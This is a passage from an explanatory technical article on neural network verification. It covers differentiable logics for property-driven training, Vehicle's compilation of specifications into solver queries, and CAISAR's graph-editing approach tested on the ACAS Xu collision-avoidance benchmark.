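| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Yager | max(1 − √((1 − a)² + (1 − b)²), 0) | min(√(a² + b²), 1) | 0.55 | 1 |

As the last column shows, joining two partly false statements with "or" can produce a completely true one in Łukasiewicz and Yager logic. Training would then stop where neither alternative holds. *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls the missing property soundness, which means that a low loss guarantees that the network satisfies the specification. A logic is complete if a network that satisfies the specification always gets a low loss, and adequate if it is both sound and complete.

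Completeness fails too, and for all the fuzzy logics, because of how they handle comparisons. They must convert the gap between two numbers to a value from 0 to 1. One way is to divide the gap by the sum of the numbers, so "5 ≤ 3" gets a truth value of 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Its negation, which is true, gets 0.25 in the version of Gödel logic that Ślusarz and colleagues used. A network could satisfy such a constraint and still have a large loss.

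The squeezing also changes how much large violations matter. For the readings and output above, the failed comparison "2 ≤ 1.25" has a truth value of about 0.77 with this scaling. The worst case for the controller that always returns 0 is "9.75 ≤ 1.25", which has a truth value of about 0.23. In DL2, the same two violations are 0.75 and 8.5, in the units of the specification.

Gödel logic has a different weakness. Improving one condition doesn't change the value of an "and" while another condition is worse, so raising the 0.8 in the table to 0.9 leaves the value at 0.6. Varnai and Dimarogonas, who designed a logic for reinforcement learning known as STL, introduced the term shadow-lifting for the requirement that an "and" should improve whenever one of its parts does. They proved that no logic can combine shadow-lifting with two other natural features: that "P and P" has the same value as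 P, and that grouping doesn't matter in "P and Q and R". DL2 lacks the first, so accidentally writing `cancelsForecast x` twice, joined by "and", would double its loss to 1.5 at the point above and double its weight relative to the rest of the training.

### What the Rocq proofs cover

Affeldt and colleagues doubt that experiments alone can settle which logic to use, so they formalised all of these logics, along with two versions of STL, in about 9,400 lines of Rocq.

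One group of proofs concerns shadow-lifting. The proof for DL2 takes a line or two, because the slope of a sum with respect to each of its terms is 1. The proof for the product logic is almost as easy. The original argument for STL covered only one of two cases, and Affeldt and colleagues had to add L'Hôpital's rule to Rocq's mathematical library to finish it. Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Yager logic lack shadow-lifting because their versions of "and" use min or max.

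A second group of proofs shows that the four fuzzy logics and DL2 are residuated lattices. In such a structure "and" and "implies" fit together, so that "a and b" is at most as true as c exactly when b is at most as true as "a implies c". DL2 as published didn't meet this definition, and Affeldt and colleagues changed it in three ways:

- They reversed the sign, so that 0 is still true but false formulas have negative values. A larger number then means "truer", as in the other logics.
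- They added min and max as a second "and" and "or" beside the original sum and product.
- They gave it an implication of its own, −max(a − b, 0), which is negative only when the conclusion is falser than the premise.

These changes also let them write inference rules for DL2 and prove them sound, apparently for the first time. The rules exclude the original "or" because it doesn't mirror the original "and" in the way the theory needs. They judge DL2 and the product logic the most promising on the properties they compared.

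The work also revealed mistakes in earlier pen-and-paper proofs, including some by members of the same team. Several concerned the scaling of comparisons to the range from 0 to 1, which had seemed so obviously right that nobody had written out a proof.

None of this shows that a network with a low loss meets its specification. The formalised language has no quantifiers, and Affeldt and colleagues leave adequacy for formulas with comparisons to future work. Ślusarz and colleagues had proved on paper that a DL2 loss of exactly 0 means the formula holds, even if it has quantifiers. Daggitt and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that Vehicle's losses and solver queries agree in a general sense.

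### Random points and worst points

Even if the logic is sound, a training program can test only some of the infinitely many pairs of readings, so a loss of 0 on those pairs doesn't show that the property holds for the others.

Random sampling can miss a serious fault for a long time. For example, a controller might be exactly right except when both readings are above 3 metres. That corner makes up 1/676 of the region, so a batch of 100 random pairs misses it 86% of the time. When a pair lands there, averaging over the batch divides its violation by 100.

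The alternative is to search for the worst point, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which holds the weights fixed and changes the input. PGD starts from some pair of readings and calculates how the loss would change with each one. It then takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any reading outside the permitted range back to the limit, and repeats. For the controller that always returns 0, a search starting from a current reading of 2 and a previous reading of 1 begins with a loss of 1.75. It raises the current reading and lowers the previous one until they reach 3.25 and −3.25, where the loss is 8.5. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that point.

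The search can also fail because DL2's loss is flat at 0 wherever the property holds, so a search that starts there has no slope to climb. Only a search that started in the faulty corner described above would find the fault, and 80 random starts would include such a point about 11% of the time. A fault with edges that sharp is contrived, but the training method doesn't rule it out. Daggitt and colleagues regard how training could guarantee the specification as an open problem.

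### Experiments with digits and a gliding drone

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, measured how much difference such training makes. Their Python library works on the same principle as Vehicle, whose training algorithm was unfinished at the time. Given a property of the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", the library turns P into a box of permitted inputs and Q into a loss, then uses a version of PGD to search the box for the point where that loss is highest. The training program minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at that point, and adjusts the weighting automatically.

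The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small image network. The property, robustness, required that no output change by more than 0.05 if no pixel changed by more than 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Flinkow and colleagues trained each network for 100 epochs and checked the property both at random points in the box around each test image and at points that a PGD search found.

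| Training | Correct digits | Property holds at random points | Property holds at searched points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.30% | 85.64% | 0.49% |
| With DL2 | 96.96% | 98.08% | 92.38% |
| With a fuzzy logic | 86.27% | 99.15% | 92.18% |

The ordinary network looks fairly robust at random points, but the search found a violation near almost every image. DL2 raised the share of images with no violation found from under 1% to over 92%. It lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, while the fuzzy logic lowered it by thirteen. The figures come from whichever of the last ten epochs did best on the test set, which makes all three networks look slightly better than they are.

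This property also differs slightly from the one that most verification work checks, which is that the predicted digit stays the same. If a network gives one digit a score of 0.51 and another 0.49, both scores can move by 0.02 and change the prediction without violating the limit of 0.05. Flinkow and colleagues cite earlier findings that training for one kind of robustness doesn't necessarily produce another.

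The second experiment, which is closer to the car example, concerns a gliding drone modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The drone steers by shifting its centre of mass and should glide down a straight line. A network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons receives six inputs, including velocities, pitch angle and position, and returns the position of the centre of mass, between 0.181 and 0.193. Flinkow and colleagues trained separate networks for four properties, and the table gives the share of searched points at which each property held.

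| Property | Ordinary training | DL2 | Fuzzy logics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line: pitch down | 34% | 98% | 98% |
| Near the line at a suitable pitch: intermediate output | 0% | 95% | 83–86% |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly: pitch up | 0% | 95% | 92% |
| Near the line: output changes at most 0.3 times as much as the input | 0% | 72% | 94% |

At random points, all the specially trained networks satisfied their properties 100% of the time, so random sampling alone would have missed every remaining violation. Neither kind of logic gave better results in every case. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each was calculated from 64 points. If so, the difference between 95% and 92% in the third row is two of those 64 points.

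Training with the property again made the network worse at its main task. Its typical error in reproducing the desired output rose from 0.00036 to between 0.00066 and 0.0022. The output range is only 0.012, so the error rose from 3% of the range to as much as 18%. Flinkow and colleagues don't report whether the drone still followed its line acceptably with an error of that size.

Their method also needs fixed limits for each input, so the permitted inputs must form a box. The car's readings do, but the drone's original specification doesn't, because the permitted height depends on the horizontal position. A specification with a slanted boundary would have to be simplified for training, and the network would then be trained on one region and verified on another.

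Neither experiment ran a solver, so none of these networks has been proved to satisfy its property. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) trains networks on a formula and then uses Vehicle and Marabou to verify them against the same formula. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-dosing network, uses all three of Vehicle's backends on a single specification.

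### Writing the weights directly

Some specifications can be satisfied without training. The formula c = s − 2s′ satisfies the car property exactly, and in the network's normalised inputs it becomes 4 − 16x₀ + 8x₁. A single neuron with weights −16 and 8 and a bias of 4 computes this, so the parameters can be set by hand.

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, had a language model do this for harder functions. Given a specification in ordinary English, the model writes a short Python program that sets every weight, without training data or a loss. They started with 15 such networks, for tasks such as validating card numbers, checking Sudoku grids and finding shortest paths, and proved 12 of them exact on every input in a stated domain, one after correcting a single constant. The proof for card numbers covers all 10¹⁶ possible digit strings and took only a tenth of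 a second, because the network's internal sums pass through just 145 distinct states.

All 12 proofs also hold for the floating-point arithmetic that the networks run in. In 11 of the networks, the weights are small whole numbers or short binary fractions, so the computer adds without rounding as long as the sums stay below a certain size. For the twelfth, which reads Roman numerals, Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that the rounding error is too small to change the answer.

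To test whether Claude Opus 5.5 was just recalling known solutions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 new specifications with random tables and gave each to a fresh session. They proved that 25 of the first attempts were exact. The other five, all tax schedules, were within 11 cents of the correct tax at every whole dollar up to $2 million. A smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed 23 of the 30, or 25 when it could reason for longer and run its code.

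Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained networks of the same shapes on examples. On card numbers, training never did better than guessing, even after ten million examples, but on Sudoku grids it reached 100%. They note that the comparison is uneven, because the language model is given the rule and the training program gets only examples. A loss compiled from a specification would fall somewhere in between, but they didn't test one.

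The method needs a specification that determines, or nearly determines, the right output for every input. The car property only sets limits, and a real controller would also have to learn from data how to drive well within them. When a complete rule exists, Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that an ordinary program is usually simpler than a network, unless the hardware or the surrounding system requires a network.

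## Rewriting a property in the solver's own variables

The hand translation of the car property needed only one line of algebra per sensor reading because each network input depended on a single reading. A compiler needs a method that also works when the inputs mix several quantities or when there are thousands of them. Daggitt and colleagues describe such a method in the 2026 version of *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* and have implemented it in Vehicle.

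Their opening example has a network f with two inputs and one output. The property is that there are positive numbers a₀ and a₁ for which f(a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁) is also positive. They call a₀ and a₁ user variables because the specification's author introduced them. The network's inputs x₀ and x₁ and its output y are network variables.

For a general-purpose logic solver, a compiler could declare all five variables, add the equations x₀ = a₀ + a₁ and x₁ = a₀ − a₁, and leave the rest to the solver. VNN-LIB allows only the network variables. Most neural network solvers start from a set of possible inputs and calculate what each layer can do to it, so they have no place for a quantity outside the network. The compiler therefore has to solve the equations itself. Adding them gives a₀ and subtracting them gives a₁:

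a₀ = 0.5(x₀ + x₁) and a₁ = 0.5(x₀ − x₁).

It then puts these expressions wherever the property mentions a₀ or a₁. In VNN-LIB 2.0 the result looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  x Real [2])
  (declare-output y Real []))
(assert (> (* 0.5 (+ x[0] x[1])) 0))
(assert (> (* 0.5 (- x[0] x[1])) 0))
(assert (> y 0))
```

The first two assertions together require x₀ to be greater than the absolute value of x₁, which isn't obvious from the original property. If the solver returns x₀ = 3 and x₁ = 1, the same equations convert the answer back to a₀ = 2 and a₁ = 1.

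Two equations are easy to solve, but even a network for MNIST, a toy problem with small images of digits, has 784 inputs. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method of solving for one unknown and substituting it into the remaining equations, takes time that grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, and the cube of 784 is about 480 million.

### From "for every" to a tree of searches

The algorithm begins with the outermost "and", "or" and "not" of a property and works inwards until it meets a quantifier. An example from Vehicle's *Verifying a specification*, a page of the manual, shows why one query may not be enough:

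```
(forall x . f x ! 0 >= 0.5) and (exists y . f y ! 0 >= 0.75)
```

The compiler negates the first half, as it did the car property, so the solver searches for an output below 0.5, and the half is true if it finds none. The second half needs no negation, so the solver searches directly for an input whose output is at least 0.75, and the half is true if it finds one. No single query can express the whole property, because the first search has to fail and the second has to succeed.

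The compiler therefore produces a tree whose inner nodes are "and" or "or" and whose leaves each hold a list of queries. It marks a leaf if it negated the condition. An unmarked leaf is true if at least one of its queries has a solution, and a marked leaf is true if none has. In the example, an "and" node joins a marked leaf to an unmarked one. Vehicle saves the tree next to the queries, runs the solver on each query, and uses the answers to work out whether the original property holds.

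As in DL2, a "not" moves inwards to the comparisons, so "not (x ≥ 7 and y < 3)" becomes "x < 7 or y ≥ 3". An "and" under a `forall` therefore becomes an "or", and each alternative may need its own query. This is why the car property, with its upper and lower limits, became two queries for Marabou. According to Vehicle's manual, `if` statements and an "or" under an `exists` can also increase the number of queries. The number can grow quickly, because ten two-way choices joined by "and" have 1,024 combinations. VNN-LIB supports "or", so the algorithm keeps alternatives in one query whenever the user variables have the same solutions in all of them.

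### Two calls to the car's controller

A new property of the car shows what happens inside a quantifier. Suppose an engineer wants the controller to be monotone: if the previous reading stays the same and the current reading increases, the change in velocity must not increase. In the car's specification, with a function `inRange` for the limits of ±3.25 metres, this would be

```
monotone = forall r1 r2 s .
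  inRange r1 and inRange r2 and inRange s and r1 <= r2 =>
    controller (normalise [r2, s]) ! velocity
      <= controller (normalise [r1, s]) ! velocity
```

Negating the property turns it into a search for in-range readings r₁, r₂ and s where r₁ ≤ r₂ and the output is greater for (r₂, s) than for (r₁, s).

The compiler now removes the calls to the network. It invents inputs x₀ and x₁ and an output y for the call with r₁, and inputs z₀ and z₁ and an output w for the call with r₂. It replaces each call with its output, which leaves the condition w > y, and records what the inputs have to equal:

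- x₀ = (r₁ + 4)/8
- x₁ = (s + 4)/8
- z₀ = (r₂ + 4)/8
- z₁ = (s + 4)/8

Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, describes this step as changing the network from a function to a relation. If one call's input contains another call, as in f(g(a)), the recorded equation still contains a call, so the compiler repeats the step on that equation.

There are four equations but only three user variables. The first three equations give r₁ = 8x₀ − 4, s = 8x₁ − 4 and r₂ = 8z₀ − 4. Substituting s into the fourth leaves z₁ = x₁, an equation between network variables that stays in the query. After simplification, the query is:

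```
0.09375 <= x0, x1, z0, z1 <= 0.90625
x0 <= z0
x1 == z1
w > y
```

The equation x₁ = z₁ gives both calls the same previous reading. Without it, the solver could pick a different previous reading for each call and report violations unrelated to monotonicity. The query needs VNN-LIB 2.0, which, as Roy and colleagues define it, lets a query declare a second network `equal-to` the first.

### Whole tensors before single elements

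In a typical robustness property, the user variable u is an entire picture that goes straight into the network. The recorded equation is x = u, so a single substitution removes all 784 pixels of u. Solving for each pixel separately would be slow and is usually unnecessary.

The algorithm always looks for an equation for the whole tensor first. If it can't find one, it splits the tensor into rows and tries each row, then splits any row that fails, and so on down to single numbers. The monotonicity property needs single numbers from the start because it builds each input from separate readings, but there are only three of them.

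The compiler can also eliminate variables using equations that don't come from network inputs. If a specification contains "f(u) ≤ 1 and u = v", the compiler can replace v with u even though the network never receives v. The alternatives in an "or" can give different solutions for the same variable. If one contains v = x and another contains v = x + 2, the compiler makes a separate query for each.

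If every call had its own variables, the solver would have to process two copies of the same network for "f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1", which contains two calls. This can increase the solver's running time exponentially. The car property has the same problem, because −1.25 < … < 1.25 stands for two comparisons, each with a call to `controller`.

Daggitt and colleagues' compiler looks for duplicate network calls after it has eliminated the user variables, when every remaining equation is between network variables. It groups inputs that are linked by equations, either directly or through a chain, and keeps one call from each group. Comparing only the text of the calls would miss duplicates such as those in the query for "f(u) > 0 and f(v) < 1 and u = v", where the two calls have the same input only because of the equation u = v.

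It does this at every level of the tensor, because two tensors are equal if all their rows are. The test case calls a network on four 2 × 2 tensors. The second equals the first by an explicit equation, and the fourth consists of pieces that equal the matching pieces of the first. The third shares only one row with the first, so the compiler reduces the four calls to two.

Daggitt and colleagues argue that these steps preserve the meaning of a specification, but they leave a full formal proof of the algorithm to future work. Most steps rewrite a formula in place. The exception is the step that records equations for network inputs, and each equation constrains only a variable that the compiler has just created. The component that solves the equations does all the arithmetic, so the algorithm is sound for any kind of number for which that component is sound.

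That condition matters because computers round numbers, so algebra that is correct for real numbers can fail in a program. In the opening example, if a₀ is 1 and a₁ is 10⁻²⁰, then a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁ both round to 1 in double-precision arithmetic. Solving for a₁ then gives 0, which isn't positive, so the query wrongly excludes the input (1, 1).

### Half a second for 42 queries

Daggitt and colleagues timed the compiler on a laptop processor, excluding type-checking. The first of their three specifications contains all ten properties of ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark about aircraft collision avoidance. Vehicle compiled it into 42 queries in an average of 0.470 seconds over ten runs.

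The other two specifications express robustness and monotonicity for networks of any size. When Daggitt and colleagues varied the number of inputs from 100 to 6,000, the compile time grew linearly. No compiler could achieve better than linear growth here, because the queries need at least one assertion per input.

One experiment tested how much whole-tensor substitution contributed by making the compiler always split tensors into single elements first. Compile time for robustness soon became impractical, even for fairly small networks.

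In the worst case, the normal compiler behaves the same way. It may have to search for an equation for the tensor, for every row, and for every element, and each search may have to read equations that mention all the elements. If a tensor has N elements and M parts, counting both rows and elements, the worst case takes at least N × M steps. For a 28 × 28 picture, N is 784 and M is 812, which gives about 640,000 steps. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, it is about 30 billion. Both the number of elements and the number of steps grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

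Daggitt and colleagues call this case pathological, which seems fair for published specifications. Properties of large inputs usually treat the image as a unit, while properties that pick out individual inputs, such as those of ACAS Xu, tend to involve networks with few inputs. But the linear timings don't carry over to an embedding that mixes the elements of a large input, for example by computing each network input from several neighbouring pixels. The tests also stop at 6,000 inputs, roughly a colour image 45 pixels square. For specifications like those tested, though, compilation is unlikely to be the bottleneck, since the solver may need hours for the resulting queries.

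### Quantifiers inside quantifiers

Some properties have no equivalent tree of queries, however long the compiler works. Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues (2023), in *Compiling Higher-Order Specifications to SMT Solvers*, use this example, where f returns a single number:

```
inRange : Real -> Bool
inRange y = exists x . f x == y

zeroAndOneInRange : Bool
zeroAndOneInRange = inRange 0 and inRange 1

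surjective : Bool
surjective = forall y . inRange y
```

This `inRange` concerns the outputs f can produce, unlike the one for the car's sensor readings. Vehicle compiles the second definition into two searches, one for an input that gives 0 and one for an input that gives 1. It rejects the third, which requires that f can produce every real number.

Negating `surjective` gives a search for a number y that f never produces. A solver could propose a y, but it would then have to show that no x leads to it, and a query cannot express that requirement. Daggitt and colleagues call a `forall` with an `exists` inside it, or the reverse, "alternating quantifiers".

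An engineer might want such a property, for example that every acceleration between −3 and 1 is the cruise-control network's output for some situation on the road. The engineer can still check a list of particular accelerations, as `zeroAndOneInRange` does with 0 and 1, but this guarantees less.

The problem isn't always easy to recognise in the text. `forall y . not (forall x . f x != y)` contains only `forall`, but it means the same as `surjective` because the `not` turns the inner quantifier into an `exists`. But "for every x, some element of f(x) is at most 1" is acceptable for a network with five outputs, because the compiler can write the "some" as an "or" with five parts.

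### Explaining a rejection

The definition of `inRange` is harmless by itself, and in a long file it may be far from the line that misuses it. Some specifications have more than 300 lines, according to the 2025 Vehicle paper. If a message only reported that quantifiers alternate, the user would have to find them.

Vehicle uses its type-checker to trace the cause. Daggitt and colleagues attach hidden labels to the types `Real` and `Bool`. One label records whether an expression is constant, linear or non-linear in the quantified variables. The other, which only `Bool` has, records the quantifiers: none, only `forall`, only `exists`, both side by side, or alternating. The type-checker calculates the labels starting from the innermost expressions. A constant times a linear expression is linear, and the product of two linear expressions is non-linear. A "not" swaps `forall` and `exists` in the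 label. A `forall` over real numbers, applied to something labelled `exists`, gives "alternating", but a `forall` over positions in a tensor leaves the label unchanged.

Each label also includes a record of its origin, so the compiler can explain how a bad label arose. For `surjective`, the message gives the line and column of the inner `exists`, then the call to `inRange` that introduced it, then the position of the outer `forall`. The user doesn't have to write extra types to get this explanation.

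It works the same way for multiplication. In one of their examples, a function `square` returns y * y, and a later property compares the network's output with `square x`. The message points to the multiplication inside `square` and traces each operand back through the function call to the quantifier that introduced x.

Daggitt and colleagues compared this with two established tools. Z3, a general logic solver, correctly reported non-linear arithmetic in a small test file but didn't locate the multiplication. F*, a verification language, responded to an alternating property with suggestions such as raising its resource limits, which wouldn't have helped.

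The labels are cautious, so they are sometimes wrong. The expression x * x − x * x is always 0, but the type-checker labels it non-linear because it doesn't simplify before labelling. If Vehicle used the labels to decide what to accept, it would reject some valid specifications. In the 2025 paper, Daggitt and colleagues describe running the analysis only after compilation has failed, when Vehicle re-checks the specification with the labelled types to explain why it is unverifiable. This approach accepts every valid specification but occasionally gives a misleading explanation.

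### Embeddings that algebra can't undo

To get from a property in metres to a property of the bare network, the compiler has to recover the user variables from the network's inputs. It can therefore close the embedding gap automatically only where its equation solver can undo the embedding. Rescaling each quantity separately, the most familiar kind of normalisation, is easy to undo. A square is already too much for a solver limited to linear equations:

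```
forall a . 0 <= a <= 2 => f [a * a] ! 0 >= 0.5
```

The network receives x = a². A person can see that x runs from 0 to 4, so the property constrains the network only on that interval. A linear equation solver can't solve this equation for a, so the compiler stops with an error. The algorithm of Daggitt and colleagues works with any equation solver, and a solver that handled squares would return two solutions, a = √x and a = −√x.

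Vehicle's manual also rules out "forall x . x * x > 2 => f [x, 2] >= 0.5", although the network receives x itself and the algorithm has no transformation to invert. The algorithm could produce a query with the condition x₀ · x₀ > 2, but few neural network solvers would accept this non-linear condition.

An embedding can also be linear and lose information. Suppose a network receives only the average of two sensor readings, x = (a₀ + a₁)/2, each between −3.25 and 3.25. The compiler can solve for a₀ = 2x − a₁, but no equation is left for a₁, so the algorithm in the 2026 paper would report an error. The 2025 paper by Daggitt and colleagues mentions a second technique, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes a variable using inequalities. Here a₁ must be at least both −3.25 and 2x − 3.25, and at most both 3.25 and 2x + 3.25. A suitable a₁ exists exactly when each lower limit is no greater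 than each upper limit, which simplifies to −3.25 ≤ x ≤ 3.25. So an embedding doesn't always need a full inverse, as long as the compiler can work out which network inputs are possible.

Angles are harder to rewrite. Engineers often give a network the sine and cosine of a direction, so that 359° and 1° produce similar inputs, but linear algebra can't recover the angle from these. For directions between 0° and 90°, an engineer could let both inputs range freely from 0 to 1. As with a "Yes" or "No" input allowed to range from 0 to 1, a counterexample might then not correspond to any real input. For example, (1, 1) matches no direction, because the squares of a sine and cosine always add up to 1. These ranges also don't help if the property compares the network's output with the angle itself, because they don't specify which angle belongs to which inputs.

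Training needs no inverse, so a specification with sines could in principle yield a valid loss but no queries. Daggitt describes the present compilation algorithm as partial. A different approach is to move the sine and cosine into the network file, so that the solver receives the angle as an input and the compiler no longer has to invert them.

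## Aircraft collision avoidance in physical units, with CAISAR

CAISAR uses this second approach. It leaves the property in the quantities the requirement uses and adds the specification's arithmetic to the network, so the solver works on a larger network with more meaningful inputs. Its developers tested the idea on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks became a standard benchmark because they have few inputs, each with a clear meaning.

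### Five inputs and five scores

ACAS Xu advises one aircraft, the ownship, when another, the intruder, comes near. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a chapter of the CAISAR manual, lists the five inputs of each ACAS Xu network. They are the distance between the aircraft, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, and the speed of each aircraft. The network returns a score for each of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. ACAS Xu gives the advice with the lowest score.

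The full system also takes into account the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are vertically separated. Katz and others, who introduced the benchmark in 2017, used 45 networks for different combinations of these two values. They also wrote ten properties. The first concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the ownship. In that situation the score for "clear of conflict" must not go above a threshold:

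distance ≥ 55,947.691, own speed ≥ 1,145 and intruder speed ≤ 60 imply score ≤ 1,500.

Distances are in feet and speeds in feet per second, so the intruder is at least 17 kilometres away and moves at 18 metres per second or less.

The networks use rescaled values, and solvers usually receive the property in that form. The table shows the conversion for each number in the requirement.

| Quantity | Requirement | Subtract | Divide by | Solver's version |
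|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | at least 55,947.691 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | at least 0.6 |
| Own speed | at least 1,145 | 650 | 1,100 | at least 0.45 |
| Intruder speed | at most 60 | 600 | 1,200 | at most −0.45 |
| Score | at most 1,500 | 7.5189 | 373.95 | at most 3.9911 |

An older specification in CAISAR's manual contains only the numbers in the last column, written as exact floating-point values with more than 60 decimal places. The limit of 0.6, for example, begins 0.59999999999999997779. A reviewer who knows aircraft would have trouble recognising any of these numbers, and a negative speed limit looks like a mistake.

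The older specification also has limits that the requirement doesn't mention. It stops at a rescaled distance of about 0.68, which is 60,760 feet, or roughly ten nautical miles. A proof of this query therefore covers only a band of distances less than 5,000 feet wide, although the requirement seems to cover every distant intruder.

### The property as a contract

Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, write the first property in its original numbers. Their specification is a short program with conditions attached, condensed here and with most names changed:

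```
let clear_score (x: input) : t
  requires { has_length x 5 /\ valid_input x /\ distant_and_slow x }
  ensures  { result .<= (1500.0:t) }
= let scaled = normalise x in
  let scores = nn @@ scaled in
  denormalise (scores[clear_of_conflict])
```

The language is WhyML, which Why3 users also use for ordinary programs. Values of type `t` are floating-point numbers, the dots mark floating-point operations, and `@@` applies a network to a vector. The `requires` lines give the conditions assumed of the function's input, and the `ensures` line gives the condition its result must satisfy. Programmers call these conditions together a contract.

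The body of the function has the form u∘f∘e from the three lemmas. `normalise` is the embedding function e, which subtracts and divides as in the table above. `nn` is the network f, and `denormalise` is the unembedding function u, which reverses the conversion for the score. The contract is the property Φ, and the limit of 1,500 appears in it unchanged.

As in Vehicle, the types wouldn't catch a missing rescaling, because `x` and `scaled` are both vectors of floating-point numbers.

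### From WhyML to nine tools

Why3 can turn a program and its contract into a logical formula, which it passes to separate provers. CAISAR extends Why3 with types and operations for networks, vectors and datasets, and has to remove these before a solver can process the result.

It does this by interpretation, evaluating every part of the formula it can. It loads the ONNX file, reads any dataset from a CSV file, and replaces a condition on all elements of a vector with one condition per element. This last step requires the vector's length, which is part of the type in Vehicle but which the user supplies in WhyML with a condition such as `has_length x 5`. Like Vehicle, CAISAR can't directly handle a "for every" with a "there exists" inside it.

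CAISAR represents the network itself in an internal format called the Neural Intermediate Representation (NIR). NIR is a graph much like an ONNX file's, and each node is an operation with known input and output sizes. It covers only some of ONNX's 193 operations. CAISAR can read networks in two file formats into this graph and write the graph out as ONNX, VNN-LIB or formulas for general logic solvers.

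Alberti and colleagues count nine supported tools:

- α-β-CROWN, PyRAT, Marabou and nnenum verify neural networks.
- SAVer verifies support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.
- cvc5, Z3 and Alt-Ergo are general logic solvers.
- AIMOS tests a model and proves nothing. It transforms inputs in a way that should have a predictable effect and checks whether the outputs follow.

In 2022, Girard-Satabin and colleagues used AIMOS to test the 45 ACAS Xu networks for mirror symmetry, meaning that reflecting the situation should change a recommended left turn to a right turn. The networks gave the expected answer between 89.7% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the advice.

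CAISAR's manual has an example of why several solvers are useful. Marabou could not decide the first ACAS Xu property, in its rescaled form, within ten minutes, but nnenum proved it within the same limit. To switch from Marabou to nnenum, the user changed one word in the command and did not have to change the specification.

### Building one network out of several

The specification of `clear_score` still contains arithmetic before and after the network, which VNN-LIB 1.0 can't express. CAISAR therefore uses graph editing to move parts of the formula into the network's graph.

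Alberti and colleagues explain the method with two small networks. nn₁ has one input, nn₂ has two, and each has one output. The property is that, for all x₀, x₁ and ε in given ranges,

nn₂(nn₁(x₁), x₁ + ε) + nn₁(x₀) > 0.

This formula adds two numbers before they reach a network, uses more than one network, and feeds the output of one into another. CAISAR builds a new network, nn₃, whose single input tensor holds x₀, x₁ and ε. Its graph works as follows:

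1. `Gather` operations pick the three numbers out of the tensor.
2. An `Add` operation computes x₁ + ε.
3. One copy of nn₁ receives x₁ and another receives x₀.
4. A `Concat` operation joins nn₁(x₁) and x₁ + ε into a tensor of two elements, which goes into a copy of nn₂.
5. A last `Add` operation adds nn₁(x₀) to the output of nn₂.

The property is now nn₃(x₀, x₁, ε) > 0, with the same ranges as before. It has one network, limits on the inputs and a condition on the output, which is the form existing solvers take as input.

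CAISAR compares the formula with a list of translations to find the parts it can move. It turns a sum into an `Add` node and a product into a `Mul` node. Where one network receives another's output, CAISAR copies the outer network and replaces its input node with the inner one.

For the car in the crosswind, the same method could produce a network that takes two readings in metres, rescales each with (s + 4)/8, runs the controller and adds 2s′ − s to the controller's output. The solver would search for readings between −3.25 and 3.25 that give a result of at least 1.25 or at most −1.25. These numbers come directly from the requirement, whereas Vehicle's queries contained 0.09375 and 5.25.

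Vehicle has to invert the embedding function to eliminate the user's variables, but graph editing only has to evaluate it. For example, averaging two sensor readings loses information, so Vehicle's published algorithm can't invert it. Graph editing would need only an addition and a multiplication by a half.

Graph editing could in principle handle squares and sines in the same way, but Alberti and colleagues restrict it to linear arithmetic because a new operation in the graph is useful only if external solvers support it. Few solvers accept ONNX's `If` operation, for example. Vehicle's embeddings are instead limited by what its own equation solver can solve.

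### Ten properties in two forms

Alberti and colleagues measured how this method affects solvers' results on the ten ACAS Xu properties, testing each property on one of the 45 networks. They gave every solver a rescaled version of each property with the original network, and a version in physical units with a network edited by CAISAR. The table shows the number of correct answers, including correct counterexamples, since two of the ten properties are false for the networks tested.

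| Solver | Correct, rescaled | Correct, physical units | Failures in physical units |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7 | 3 crashes |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2 | 8 timeouts |
| Marabou | 7 | 0 | cannot read the edited network |
| Marabou's Python version | 7 | 0 | 4 wrong counterexamples, 6 timeouts |

nnenum did best by a wide margin. Apart from the crashes, which Alberti and colleagues trace to a known bug in the part that reads ONNX files, it gave the same answers in both forms and needed at most three seconds longer for any of them.

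PyRAT slowed down much more. In physical units, the first property took 11 seconds instead of 8, and the second took 38 instead of 19. The tenth took 13 seconds in rescaled form, but PyRAT had not returned an answer after four minutes in physical units.

Alberti and colleagues attribute the overhead to the way CAISAR builds the graph. CAISAR splits the input into single numbers, processes each one with its own small operations, and joins the results. Solvers are usually designed for operations on large tensors, so they handle these small operations badly.

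For a rescaling like this one, the extra operations aren't mathematically necessary. The first layer multiplies each input by a weight w and adds a bias b, and

w · (x − m)/r + b = (w/r) · x + (b − w · m/r).

The rescaling can therefore be folded into new weights and biases without changing the network's size. A solver might still perform poorly when distances in the tens of thousands appear alongside angles below 4. But the experiment measured only one way of putting the rescaling into the network, and a better one may exist.

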